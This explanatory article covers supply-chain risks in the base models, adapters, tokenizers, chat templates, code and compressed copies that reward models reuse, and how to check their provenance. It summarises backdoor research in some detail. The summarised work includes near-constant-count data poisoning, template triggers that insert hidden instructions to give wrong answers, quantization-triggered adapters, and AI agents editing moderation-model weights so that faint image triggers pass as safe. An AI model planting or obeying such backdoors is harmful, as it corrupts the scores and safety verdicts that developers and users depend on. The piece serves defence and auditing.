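# Supply chain risks in the pretrained models that reward models are built on

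## What a reward model is and what it reuses

A reward model is an AI model that gives a numerical score to another AI system's output. Developers use the scores to train that system toward outputs people prefer, or to pick the best of several outputs. Reward models are best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard step in making chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model can rate millions of answers, more than any team of people would have time to read.

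Hardly anyone builds a reward model from nothing. Developers start from a base model, meaning an existing language or vision model that often comes from another organisation, and adapt it. That reuse creates a supply chain. A fault in the base model, whether somebody planted it or it arose by accident, can end up in the scores, and from there in the system that trains on them. How serious this is depends partly on how much of the base model survives the adaptation. (The short answer is most of it.)

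### From a base model to a score

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers turn each token into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which encodes the token and the text before it. A final component, the output head, converts the hidden state into a probability for each token that could come next. The standard way to build a reward model is to replace the output head with a reward head, which produces a single number (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*).

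In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, zhilin123 describes the ordinary reward head as one linear layer on top of the final token's hidden state. The layer multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results, so it can only use information the hidden state already encodes. In a base model with 8 billion parameters, the hidden state might hold 4,096 numbers, so the head adds about 4,096 parameters and nearly everything else comes from the base model.

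The training data are preference pairs: a prompt, two answers, and a label for which answer is better. The Bradley-Terry rule, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects scores to labels. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B has r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose A scores 2.3 and B scores 1.3. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. For each pair, the loss, which training reduces, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the human label. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if people preferred A and 1.31 if they preferred B.

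The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A score of 2.3 therefore has no fixed meaning on its own, and raw scores from two different reward models aren't comparable. The loss also directly trains the model only on the ways the two responses in a pair differ. If no pair is relevant to a topic, training does little to correct whatever ranking the base model's representation produces for it.

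### How much of the base model training changes

Developers can update every weight in the network, which is called full fine-tuning, or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-32 adapter for that matrix trains only 1.6% as many, 262,144 numbers split between two thin matrices, and adds the product of the two to the original. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained their own reward models at rank 32 with two passes over the data. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) also uses LoRA, with a single pass, on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

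LoRA keeps all of the base model's weights, although the correction it adds can change their output. Full fine-tuning could in principle overwrite anything, but in practice the steps are small and few. *WildReward* (2026), for example, reports one pass at a learning rate of 0.00001. The loss gradient for each pair is also scaled by 1 − sigmoid(gap), where the gap is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. This factor is 0.27 at a gap of 1 and 0.05 at a gap of 3, so pairs that the model already ranks well barely move the weights. The easiest way to fit the data is usually to reuse features the base model already has.

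Behavioural evidence also suggests that reward models inherit traits from their base models. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several base models on the same two preference datasets. Those built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, scored higher in mathematics than Llama-based reward models ten times their size. Qwen's own chat models are also strong at mathematics. Abilities that a base model gained during instruction tuning also seemed to carry over. Christian and colleagues found that values carry over too, with reward models ranking words differently depending on their base model. These findings don't establish whether a hidden backdoor would survive the same training.

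The two stages also differ enormously in data. NVIDIA (2026), on the public model card for one of its reward models, lists 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, most of it web text and code for pretraining the base model. Preference collections are small by comparison:

- Christian and colleagues used one set of about 77,000 pairs and drew samples from another of about 850,000.
- InternLM2-7B-Reward, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), trained on more than 2.4 million pairs.
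- Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million pairs and trained on 26 million of them, the largest figure in this group.

Preference pairs contain much less text than the base model's pretraining data. Christian and colleagues capped each text at 1,024 tokens, so 77,000 pairs contain at most 158 million tokens, or about one for every 94,000 in NVIDIA's total. Under the same cap, even 26 million pairs would come to about one token for every 280. These figures come from different models, so only their order of magnitude is meaningful. Token counts also don't measure influence, and preference training affects the scores far more directly than pretraining does.

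### How the scores train a policy

The policy is the model that the scores train or steer. The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-N sampling, which requires no training. The policy writes several answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models and 16 answers per prompt.

In reinforcement learning the policy's weights change so that high-scoring answers become more probable. If nothing held it back, the policy could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In the notation of Christian and colleagues, training looks for the policy π that maximises

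average reward − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy, π_base. The weight on the penalty is 1/β, so a large β means a light penalty. The solution is

π_r(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x,y)),

where x is the prompt, y the answer and r the score. To see why, substitute the score that this formula implies back into the objective. What remains is a constant minus (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_r), and that is largest when π equals π_r. The trained policy is therefore the starting policy with its probabilities tilted toward reward. Despite its label, π_base is the policy's own starting point, and the reward model may have grown from a different base model altogether.

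Suppose two answers start out equally likely. With β = 1, a score gap of 1 turns 50/50 into 73/27, as in the Bradley-Terry example. But Malik and colleagues set the penalty weight to 0.05 in their main runs, which makes β = 20. At that setting, a gap of only 0.1 turns 50/50 into 88/12, and a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by nearly 500 million. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the arithmetic shows why a small, consistent bias in the scores can change the policy so much.

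Many teams now run this training with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy generates a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer's score counts only relative to the group's average. Training makes answers that score above the average more likely and those that score below it less likely. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training steps of 128 prompts with 16 answers per prompt.

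*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five runs without the penalty. In those runs, the tilted-policy formula is only a loose guide, because the small adapter, the limits on each update and the developers' decision about when to stop keep the policy near its start instead.

### Scores without a reward head

A judge model is a language model that scores or compares answers while keeping its ordinary output head. The simplest kind needs only a prompt and no extra training. These judges have improved quickly. On most of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues' benchmark, a model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing earns 25%. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports 60.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B when it first reasons and writes its own grading criteria, and 75.8% for the newer and larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with self-written criteria. The best reward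 models with scoring heads reached 76% to 77% in Malik and colleagues' 2025 table, though that average includes a sixth category that the *Beyond Rubrics* figures omit.

Developers can also train a model specifically to judge answers, usually called a generative reward model. The judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* reads a conversation and two candidate answers, reasons about both, and then writes a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each answer and a ranking from 1 to 6. NVIDIA trained it with GRPO, using a penalty that grows as its numbers move away from the reference scores and deducting a further 10 points for a malformed verdict. When using the judge to train the policy, NVIDIA arranged the 16 answers to each prompt in a ring, compared each with the next, and averaged the two scores each answer received. This takes 16 comparisons per prompt, while comparing every pair would take 120.

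Which design does better seems to depend on model size. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that reward heads were ahead at 7 to 8 billion parameters but hardly improved up to 70 billion, while trained judges improved a lot between 7 and 32 billion. The benefit of training the judge is less clear. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared policies that learned from trained and untrained judges with 4 billion parameters. When the judges answered without reasoning, the trained judge's policy peaked at 961 on the study's reference rating, and the untrained judge's at 476. When the judges reasoned first, the trained judge's policy peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, below the untrained judge's 542 at the same step. Trained or not, the judge reuses everything a reward head would reuse, as well as the output head.

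Likelihood-based rewards come from solving the policy formula for the reward. The natural logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the preference-tuned model to its probability under the starting model gives the reward, up to a scale factor and a term that depends only on the prompt. An answer that the tuned model finds twice as likely as the starting model did gets a log-ratio of 0.69. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) found that this kind of reward did well on very small models, scoring 35.5 on RewardBench 2 with Qwen3-0.6B against 22.4 for a standard reward model. But its score barely rose between 8 billion parameters (51.7) and 32 billion (52.0). At 32 billion, the paper's own training method reached 74.4.

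For pictures, developers often reuse an image-text encoder such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers, and was trained on captioned images to bring the lists close together when the caption fits. That closeness can serve directly as a score for how well a generated picture matches its prompt. In robotics, the encoder can compare the camera image with a written goal, such as a closed drawer, and the robot's reward rises as the match improves. This gives a rough estimate of what a person wants. Such a setup may use no preference pairs, in which case the whole score comes from the encoder's original training. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, consider reward models for mixed sequences of images and text underexplored.

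### Which base models are in common use

The many reward models on the 2025 leaderboards were built on only a few base models. Malik and colleagues' table of top performers lists 17 models with reward heads, 13 derived from Meta's Llama 3 family and four from Google's Gemma 2, along with eight commercial chatbots acting as judges. Christian and colleagues studied Llama and Gemma because the two were so prevalent on the original RewardBench. Six of their ten models were built on Llama and four on Gemma, and all ten ranked between 3rd and 40th in September 2025. Liu and colleagues report that 16 of the top 20 models on the original RewardBench either shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on very similar data. A flaw in one popular base model could therefore affect many reward models that look independent.

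Qwen3 has since become a common choice. Liu and colleagues used it alongside Llama, and *WildReward* used it alone. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), from the online retailer Shopee, describes a judge built on a Qwen3 model that had been trained on the outputs of a DeepSeek model, so the judge depended on two outside companies. NVIDIA used Qwen3 in several successive projects. It names Qwen3-32B as the base of one judge that scores answers against stated principles, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) and NVIDIA's *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026) both describe judges built on the 235-billion-parameter version.

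| Reward model or judge | Date | Base model | Maker of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | July 2025 | Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | Alibaba, Meta |
| Judge for Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | Qwen3-235B | Alibaba |
| Judge for Shopee's CompassMax-V3 | December 2025 | DeepSeek-distilled Qwen3-8B | Alibaba, DeepSeek |
| WildReward | February 2026 | Qwen3 4B and 8B | Alibaba |
| Judge for Nemotron 3 Super | March 2026 | Qwen3-235B | Alibaba |
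| Judge for Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | Early Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA |

In the last row, NVIDIA built the judge on its own 550-billion-parameter model instead of Alibaba's weights. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) explains that NVIDIA did this because larger policies had become better at exploiting weaker reward models. Other companies' models still influenced the new judge through its training data. NVIDIA's card lists 35 billion tokens of pretraining text generated by a Qwen3 model, plus mathematics and coding data from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a successor judge that compares every answer from the policy with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4.

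Teams also have a technical reason to build the policy and the reward model from a common ancestor. Malik and colleagues trained one policy, the Llama-based Tulu 3 8B, with 17 different reward models. Results dropped sharply when the reward model started from a different model than the policy did, even if it scored well on the benchmark. If a team therefore picks both from one lineage, a fault in that lineage can enter the tilted-policy formula twice, through π_base and through r. However, the experiment covered only reward models that split text into the same tokens as the policy, and NVIDIA trained several Nemotron policies with Qwen-based judges, so matching lineages is not a universal rule.

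### Planted faults and accidental ones

A backdoor is planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input appears. The trigger is the word, phrase, style or topic that switches it on. A reward model with a backdoor might usually score answers sensibly but give a very high score to any answer that contains one odd phrase. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. If testers add the phrase to 200 poor answers and 170 of them get the high score, the rate is 85%. Testers also need to score the same answers without the phrase, because a reward model that overrates everything would also produce a high rate, even without a backdoor.

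An inherited bias is a systematic preference that a reward model gets from its base model rather than from its preference pairs. It can arise without an attacker, because the mix of text the base model learned from can leave that model favouring some words or values over others. The preference shows up on ordinary inputs, without a trigger.

A deliberately planted preference does not need a trigger, however. Christian and colleagues planted one without a trigger to check one of their measuring tools. They fine-tuned a small Gemma chat model (not a reward model) on 360 examples that favoured words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and it then answered every held-out test question with a word from their list. To someone testing the model, a preference of this kind looks like an accidental one, and a broad enough set of ordinary questions can expose either. The same questions can miss a backdoor,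 because none of them contains its trigger.

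## Listing the reused parts and who could alter them

To judge a reward model, a team first needs to know what went into it. The weights make up nearly all of a typical download, but some of the other files can also change a score. The training data matters too, though it is often missing from the download.

Nine parts belong on the list, some of which need explanation. An instruction-tuned checkpoint is a saved copy of a model that its maker has trained to follow instructions, and an adapter is a separate file containing a LoRA correction. The tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. The chat template is a short program that turns a conversation into a single text input for the model, with markers for who said what. Some repositories include model code, the Python files that the loading library needs for an unusual architecture. A compressed (or quantized) copy stores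 each weight in fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, so the model can run on cheaper hardware.

| Part | Who can change it | What a change could do to scores | Would inspecting the files show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The developer; anyone whose text enters pretraining | Shift scores everywhere, or only when a trigger appears | Not from the format; an audit of the values may find crude edits |
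| Instruction-tuned checkpoint | Whoever did the tuning or supplied its data | The same, and also change what counts as a good answer | Comparing copies shows that weights differ, not what the difference does |
| Adapter | Its author | Redirect scores on one topic while the base stays untouched | Rarely |
| Tokenizer | Anyone who repackages the model | Make the model read different words from those in the answer | Yes, by comparison with the original |
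| Chat template | Anyone who repackages the model | Add hidden text before scoring | Yes, by comparison with the original |
| Model code | The repository's owner, or someone who hijacks the account | Almost anything, including interference with training | Sometimes |
| Compressed re-upload | The re-uploader; the maker of the original weights | Bring out behaviour that the full-precision model hides | Rarely |
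| Preference pairs | The dataset's publisher and contributors | Teach a wrong ranking | Partly; a few bad pairs are easy to miss |
| AI-written labels | The labelling model's developer; whoever wrote its prompt | Pass on the labelling model's preferences | Partly; the labels are readable but the reasons aren't |

None of the attack studies below tested a model with a reward head. They mostly used chat models and moderation models. Of the two, moderation models, which screen content for safety, are more similar to reward models.

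### Three attackers

The original developer has the most power. It chooses the pretraining text, trains the weights and writes the template and any code, and it can test a planted behaviour before release. Someone who takes over the developer's account can replace the files under the same trusted name. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes this attack and two others: publishing a harmful copy as an improved version, and swapping files on their way to the user. The study was about harmful code, but the same methods would work for altered weights.

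A re-uploader publishes a changed copy of somebody else's finished model. Most re-uploaders are presumably honest, and the field depends on them because developers usually release full-precision weights and leave volunteers to make the compressed files that people run (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*). A malicious re-uploader can alter the weights, tokenizer, template and code, and can test the result as often as necessary, but reaches only the people who download that copy.

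A familiar name is weak evidence that a copy of a model is safe. Programs usually fetch a model by its author's name and the model's name, and Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how an attacker can reuse a name that its owner has given up. Attackers could also alter models by breaking into the platform that hosts them. Stokel-Walker (2026) mentions in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that AI agents hacked Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, earlier in 2026.

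Someone who can only place text where a developer will collect it has much less control. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents this attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training data grows. Earlier researchers had assumed that poisoning pretraining takes a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish.

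Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

That count may not carry over to reward models. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, and they didn't check whether a poisoned base model would skew a reward head's scores. They also put the documents straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker would have to get past the developer's filters. Their largest run used 260 billion tokens, about one fifty-seventh of the 14.8 trillion listed on NVIDIA's model card, so assuming the count stays constant at the larger scale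 is an extrapolation.

This attacker's one advantage over the re-uploader is that the poisoned text can reach every model whose developer collects it, and the resulting weights are genuinely the developer's. Signatures and lineage records, which can expose a re-uploader's changes, would therefore not reveal the poisoning.

### Why a safe file can contain an unsafe model

Many older model files use Python's pickle format, which can run commands when someone loads the file. The safetensors format removes that risk by storing only arrays of numbers, which contain nothing to execute.

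A neural network's behaviour comes from the values of its weights, and the same trusted code multiplies them with the input whether the model is sound or not. A format check can confirm that a reward head has 4,096 weights, but it can't show whether those weights, together with the layers beneath them, give a high score to one odd phrase. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) argue in *Model-as-a-Trojan* that a model can be safe to load and still malicious to run. They trained an adapter for Qwen3-8B that leaked a secret from its environment whenever the model had access to a command line, but behaved normally in plain chat.

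Safetensors also protects only the weights, and a repository can include Python files alongside them. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of the 2.1 million repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. That figure understates the problem because popular models need custom code far more often. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* that nearly half of the top 60 text-generation models on the site require it.

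In November 2026, the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model on Hugging Face whose files contained a program for stealing credentials. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a configuration file pointed the loader to the attacker's Python code, which ran before the loader read any weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims.

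For a reward model, code that acts unnoticed during training is probably the greater worry. Li, Zhou and colleagues built an example in which the attacker controlled only the model code. The victim fine-tuned the model offline on private data and later let outsiders query it. During training, the code picked out strings that looked like passwords or access keys and made the model memorise them, while the loss the victim saw stayed close to normal. The attacker could later extract the strings by querying the model.

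The experiments used Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and synthetic secrets that made up about 0.37% of the training tokens. Across three tasks, the attacker recovered 98% to 100% of the secrets character for character, and performance on the victim's task fell by less than 3%. The recovery rate dropped as the number of secrets increased, to 67% when they made up 0.68% of the tokens.

Four scanning tools did not flag the code, and neither did 20 reviews by Gemini 3 Pro and 10 by GPT-5.6 Sol, which treated it as unusual engineering. Training with differential privacy, a method that limits how much a model can learn from any one example, stopped the attack. But it also erased more than half of the gains from fine-tuning on tasks that depended on fine-tuning, and the researchers point out that malicious model code could switch the protection off.

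A reward head returns one number, so an attacker couldn't read a password out of it this way. A judge model that writes its verdicts as text is more exposed. For both designs, though, the experiment suggests that model code can change what training teaches without leaving a clear mark on the loss curve, and that could include how the model ranks answers. (This is an inference. The study stole data and didn't try to change any scores.)

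### Templates and tokenizers

Fogel and colleagues altered the chat template without changing the weights. The altered template worked normally unless the user's message contained an ordinary phrase such as "please answer precisely", in which case it inserted a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Across 18 models from seven families, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase appeared. Without the phrase, or with the phrase and the original template, accuracy changed by about two percentage points on average.

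Hugging Face's security scans passed the poisoned files because the scans look for malware and unsafe loading, and a template is plain text with ordinary program logic. Comparing the template with the official one exposes the change, which took fewer than ten lines. But many organisations customise their templates for good reasons, so a person has to read any differences.

The effect of such a template on a reward model would depend on the model's design. A judge model follows instructions, so a hidden line telling it which answer to favour could work much as it did on the chat models. A reward head has no obvious way to follow an instruction, but the extra text would still change the hidden state and therefore the score. If the trigger is in the user's prompt, both answers in a comparison get the same extra text, and their ranking changes only if the text shifts one score more than the other.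 A trigger in one answer would affect only that answer's score. As far as the studies here show, nobody has measured these effects yet.

Attackers already use templates, though rarely. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, downloaded 2,428 times in total. The GGUF format packs compressed weights, tokenizer and template into one file. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that two of the models contained a Windows trojan and the other three had hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. By November 29 Hugging Face had disabled all five, but an exact copy of one file was still available from Ollama, another distributor. The scan looked for malicious files, so it doesn't estimate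 how many models have backdoors in their weights.

The tokenizer is just as easy to edit. NVIDIA notes that it is a plain-text file, and that the frozen weights depend on one particular mapping from words to numbers. Someone who changes the mapping can make a model read one word where the user wrote another. This input change is the one that matters for a reward head, which would then score a different answer from the one the policy wrote. For a judge model, the output side matters too, because the judge could reach one verdict and print another. The security company HiddenLayer showed that replacing the text attached to a token changes the text everywhere the model outputs that token, including in classification labels.

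### Agents that edit weights

Weights used to be harder to tamper with than text files, because inserting a backdoor usually took training and poisoned data. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents insert backdoors without either. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Mythos 5.2 were given three open models that screen images for unsafe content. Each agent had to edit the weights directly and design a trigger, a faint pattern that changed each pixel by at most four brightness levels, too little for a person to notice.

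| Moderation model | Triggered images passed as safe | Share of weights changed | Cost of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard 0.5B | 93% to 98% | 0.003% | $22.52 |
| QwenGuard 3B | At least 98% | 0.019% (Opus), 0.023% (Mythos) | $15.07 (Opus), $18.95 (Mythos) |
| ShieldGemma 2 4B | At least 98% | 0.015% (Opus), 0.0003% (Mythos) | $9.80 (Opus), $29.12 (Mythos) |

The success rates cover three benchmarks and count only images that the edited model flagged when the trigger was absent. Performance on ordinary images changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a routine benchmark would not have revealed a problem. The agents worked with 100 images and didn't know which moderation policy the eventual user would apply, but the backdoors also worked under unfamiliar policies. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one of the six runs, in which Mythos was editing LlavaGuard. The other five each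 took less than two and a half hours.

A moderation model does much the same job as a reward model, because it evaluates another party's content and returns a verdict that another system acts on. ShieldGemma is especially similar because it outputs a single number, the probability that an image breaks the rules. The two agents attacked different parts of it. Opus edited the final layer to push the verdict toward "safe", while Mythos edited the vision encoder so that it encoded a triggered image like a blank grey one.

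The difference would matter to anyone who builds a reward model on top of a moderation model. Replacing the output head might weaken an edit that targets the old verdict, but an altered encoder would remain, and the new reward head would score a triggered image as if it were blank. The study didn't test this, because it put its backdoors into finished moderation models and didn't examine whether they survive further training. The attacker's access would also differ, since a user can submit a triggered image directly to a moderation system, but a trigger has to reach a reward model through a prompt or one of the policy's answers.

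In the same study, Dabholkar and colleagues gave another AI agent read-only access to the weights. It had no clean copy for comparison and was not allowed to run the model, but it flagged every backdoored model and none of the clean ones. The attacking agents had instructions to preserve normal behaviour and make the trigger work, but no instructions to hide their edits from an audit, so an attacker who expects an audit may be harder to detect.

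### Adapters and compressed copies

Compression rounds every weight, which an attacker can exploit. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) trained models that looked harmless at full precision but misbehaved after conversion to GGUF. The attacker controlled the released weights but not the conversion. The two versions differed by 88.7 percentage points on insecure code. A volunteer who compresses such a model and posts the result will spread the fault without knowing it.

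An adapter alone can do something similar. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation experiment in which the attacker supplied only an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B. The victim used the genuine base model and compressed it without any tampering. At full precision, the malicious adapter labelled 7.3% of the targeted unsafe requests as safe, the same as the clean adapter. With the base model compressed to 4 bits, the malicious adapter's rate rose to between 48% and 94%, depending on the compression method, while the clean adapter's stayed at 10% or below.

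The attack was weaker under some settings that weren't used to train the adapter, and it reached only 12% under one 8-bit method. So a test of the full-precision model can miss the backdoor completely, and a test under the wrong compression settings can understate it. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) likewise warns against validating only the uncompressed version.

Compression doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, either. When Dabholkar and colleagues compressed their edited moderation models, the ShieldGemma backdoor from the Opus run worked every time at both 4 and 8 bits. In the other edited models they tested, compression disabled the backdoor but also damaged answers on clean images.

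### Preference pairs and AI-written labels

The evidence on data is less direct. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct so that the model would comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Training on preference pairs works differently, so the result may not transfer. If it does, a low error rate is weak evidence that a large collection is safe. Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million pairs, and 0.1% of that is 26,000.

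Using an AI model to label comparisons adds another supplier. The labelling model has its own weights, tokenizer, template and training data, so strictly speaking it needs its own inventory. A reviewer can see which answer was labelled as better in each comparison, but a consistent preference, such as for a certain tone, may look like good judgement to someone reading one pair at a time. If the labelling model and the base model come from the same family, both could pass the same preference on to the reward model.

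### A filled-in inventory

Suppose a company takes over Tern-RM, an invented reward model that scores customer-service answers. A contractor trained an adapter and a reward head on an open model with 8 billion parameters. To save money, the company's servers run the adapter on a 4-bit copy of that model from a hobbyist's account. The company's inventory might look like this.

| Part | What the team found | Who could have altered it | What the files can settle |
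|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | A large developer's 2025 model; pretraining text undisclosed | The developer; anyone whose text it collected | Not whether the text contained poison |
| Instruction-tuned checkpoint | The developer's official release, still online | The developer | Whether the contractor used the official version |
| Compressed re-upload | 4-bit copy; compression settings unrecorded | The hobbyist; the developer | Little, since compression changes the weights anyway |
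| Adapter and reward head | Trained and tested at full precision only | The contractor | Almost nothing about behaviour at 4 bits |
| Tokenizer | Came with the re-upload | The hobbyist | Any change, by comparison with the official file |
| Chat template | Came with the re-upload; eight lines longer than the official one | The hobbyist | What the extra lines do, if someone reads them |
| Model code | One Python file that the official release doesn't need | The hobbyist | Perhaps its purpose; deleting it is safer |
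| Preference pairs | 60,000 public pairs, of which the contractor removed 4,000 without notes | The dataset's contributors; the contractor | Which pairs are missing, but not why |
| AI-written labels | From a commercial chatbot; version and prompt unrecorded | The chatbot's maker; the contractor | How often people disagree with a sample |

The hobbyist appears in four rows. The team can remove the hobbyist from all four by downloading the official release and compressing it in-house, which takes little effort and also eliminates the unexplained template lines and the stray Python file.

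It does nothing about the adapter. The attack of Li, Zhu and colleagues works even when the base model is genuine and nobody has tampered with the compression, and the contractor tested Tern-RM only at full precision, where such an adapter behaves well. The team therefore has to test the adapter on the exact 4-bit model that its servers will run, or pay to run the model at full precision. The labels are harder to fix because nobody can reproduce them without the chatbot's version or prompt. If people disagree with too many of the labels in the sample, the team will have to label the pairs again and retrain.

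## Checking where a base model came from

If the company that took over Tern-RM replaces the hobbyist's copy with the developer's official release, it still has to confirm that the new download is genuine, and it may also want to know what the developer started from. Several checks can help, and the quickest take a few minutes. None of them shows whether the model behaves well; that requires behavioural scans.

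### Fixed versions and file hashes

The files behind a model's name can change over time. Hugging Face keeps each version of a repository under its own identifier, but a program that loads a model by name alone gets the newest version. A team can instead pin a version by putting its exact identifier in the code, so that later uploads don't change which files the program loads.

The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, called a hash. Changing one weight in a model with 8 billion produces a completely different hash, and nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A team that records a model's hash when it tests the model can later confirm that its servers still run the same file.

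Hugging Face publishes a SHA-256 hash for each large file, so users can easily check their copy of almost any open model on the site against it. However, the hash will still match if the file was already bad when it was first published, and an attacker who controls the download page can replace the hash along with the file.

### Signatures

A digital signature links a model's files to a publisher. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for this. (OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group.) The signer lists the files in a release, each with its hash, and signs the list. The list can include the weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets, so a single signature covers them all.

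Editing a listed chat template or tokenizer, as in the attacks by HiddenLayer and by Fogel and colleagues, breaks this signature even if the weights are unchanged. Compression also breaks it because it changes the weight files, so a volunteer's 4-bit copy can have the volunteer's signature but not the developer's.

The format accepts several kinds of key, and some identify the signer more reliably than others. A company can use its own certificate system, or it can sign through Sigstore, a free service that ties the signature to an account login. It can also use a self-signed certificate, but an attacker can make one with any name on it. The person checking has to know which signer to expect, because a valid signature from an unknown signer is very little evidence of where the model came from.

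Tools for signing models are recent. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the software in April 2025. By July, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), the format was part of two large model hubs, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle. There doesn't seem to be a public count of signed models, so it is hard to say how far the practice has spread since.

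A signature shows who released a file and that the file hasn't changed since. A signed model can still behave badly, because its developer may have unknowingly trained it on poisoned text before signing it.

### Build attestations and the Miasma worm

A build attestation is a signed statement of how a file was made. The system that builds the file usually writes it automatically, recording the source code, the build system and the inputs. The best-known scheme is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). For a reward model, an attestation could record hashes of the base model and the preference pairs, along with the version of the training script. That would answer many of the questions in the Tern-RM inventory.

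npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, already supports attestations. They seem to be much rarer for trained models, although the tools exist. As ralphbean, in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, points out, the same file format can hold a model's signature, its build attestation and its list of components.

The Miasma worm, which spread through npm in June 2026, had valid provenance attestations. Microsoft (2026) found 32 altered packages, in more than 90 versions, among those that Red Hat publishes for its cloud services. The attackers had broken into the automated pipeline that builds and releases the packages and published through Red Hat's legitimate process, which gave the malicious packages authentic signatures.

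Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, explains that the attacker used an employee's GitHub account to add steps to the build instructions. The attestations were accurate, because the files had come from Red Hat's pipeline, but they couldn't show that somebody had tampered with the pipeline. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) confirms that a compromised account pushed unauthorised changes.

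Once installed, the packages stole passwords and cloud credentials. The worm then used stolen access to publish infected versions of other packages, and Microsoft reports that the worm forged attestations for those as well. Hartman reports that a second wave two days later reached another 57 packages in under two hours.

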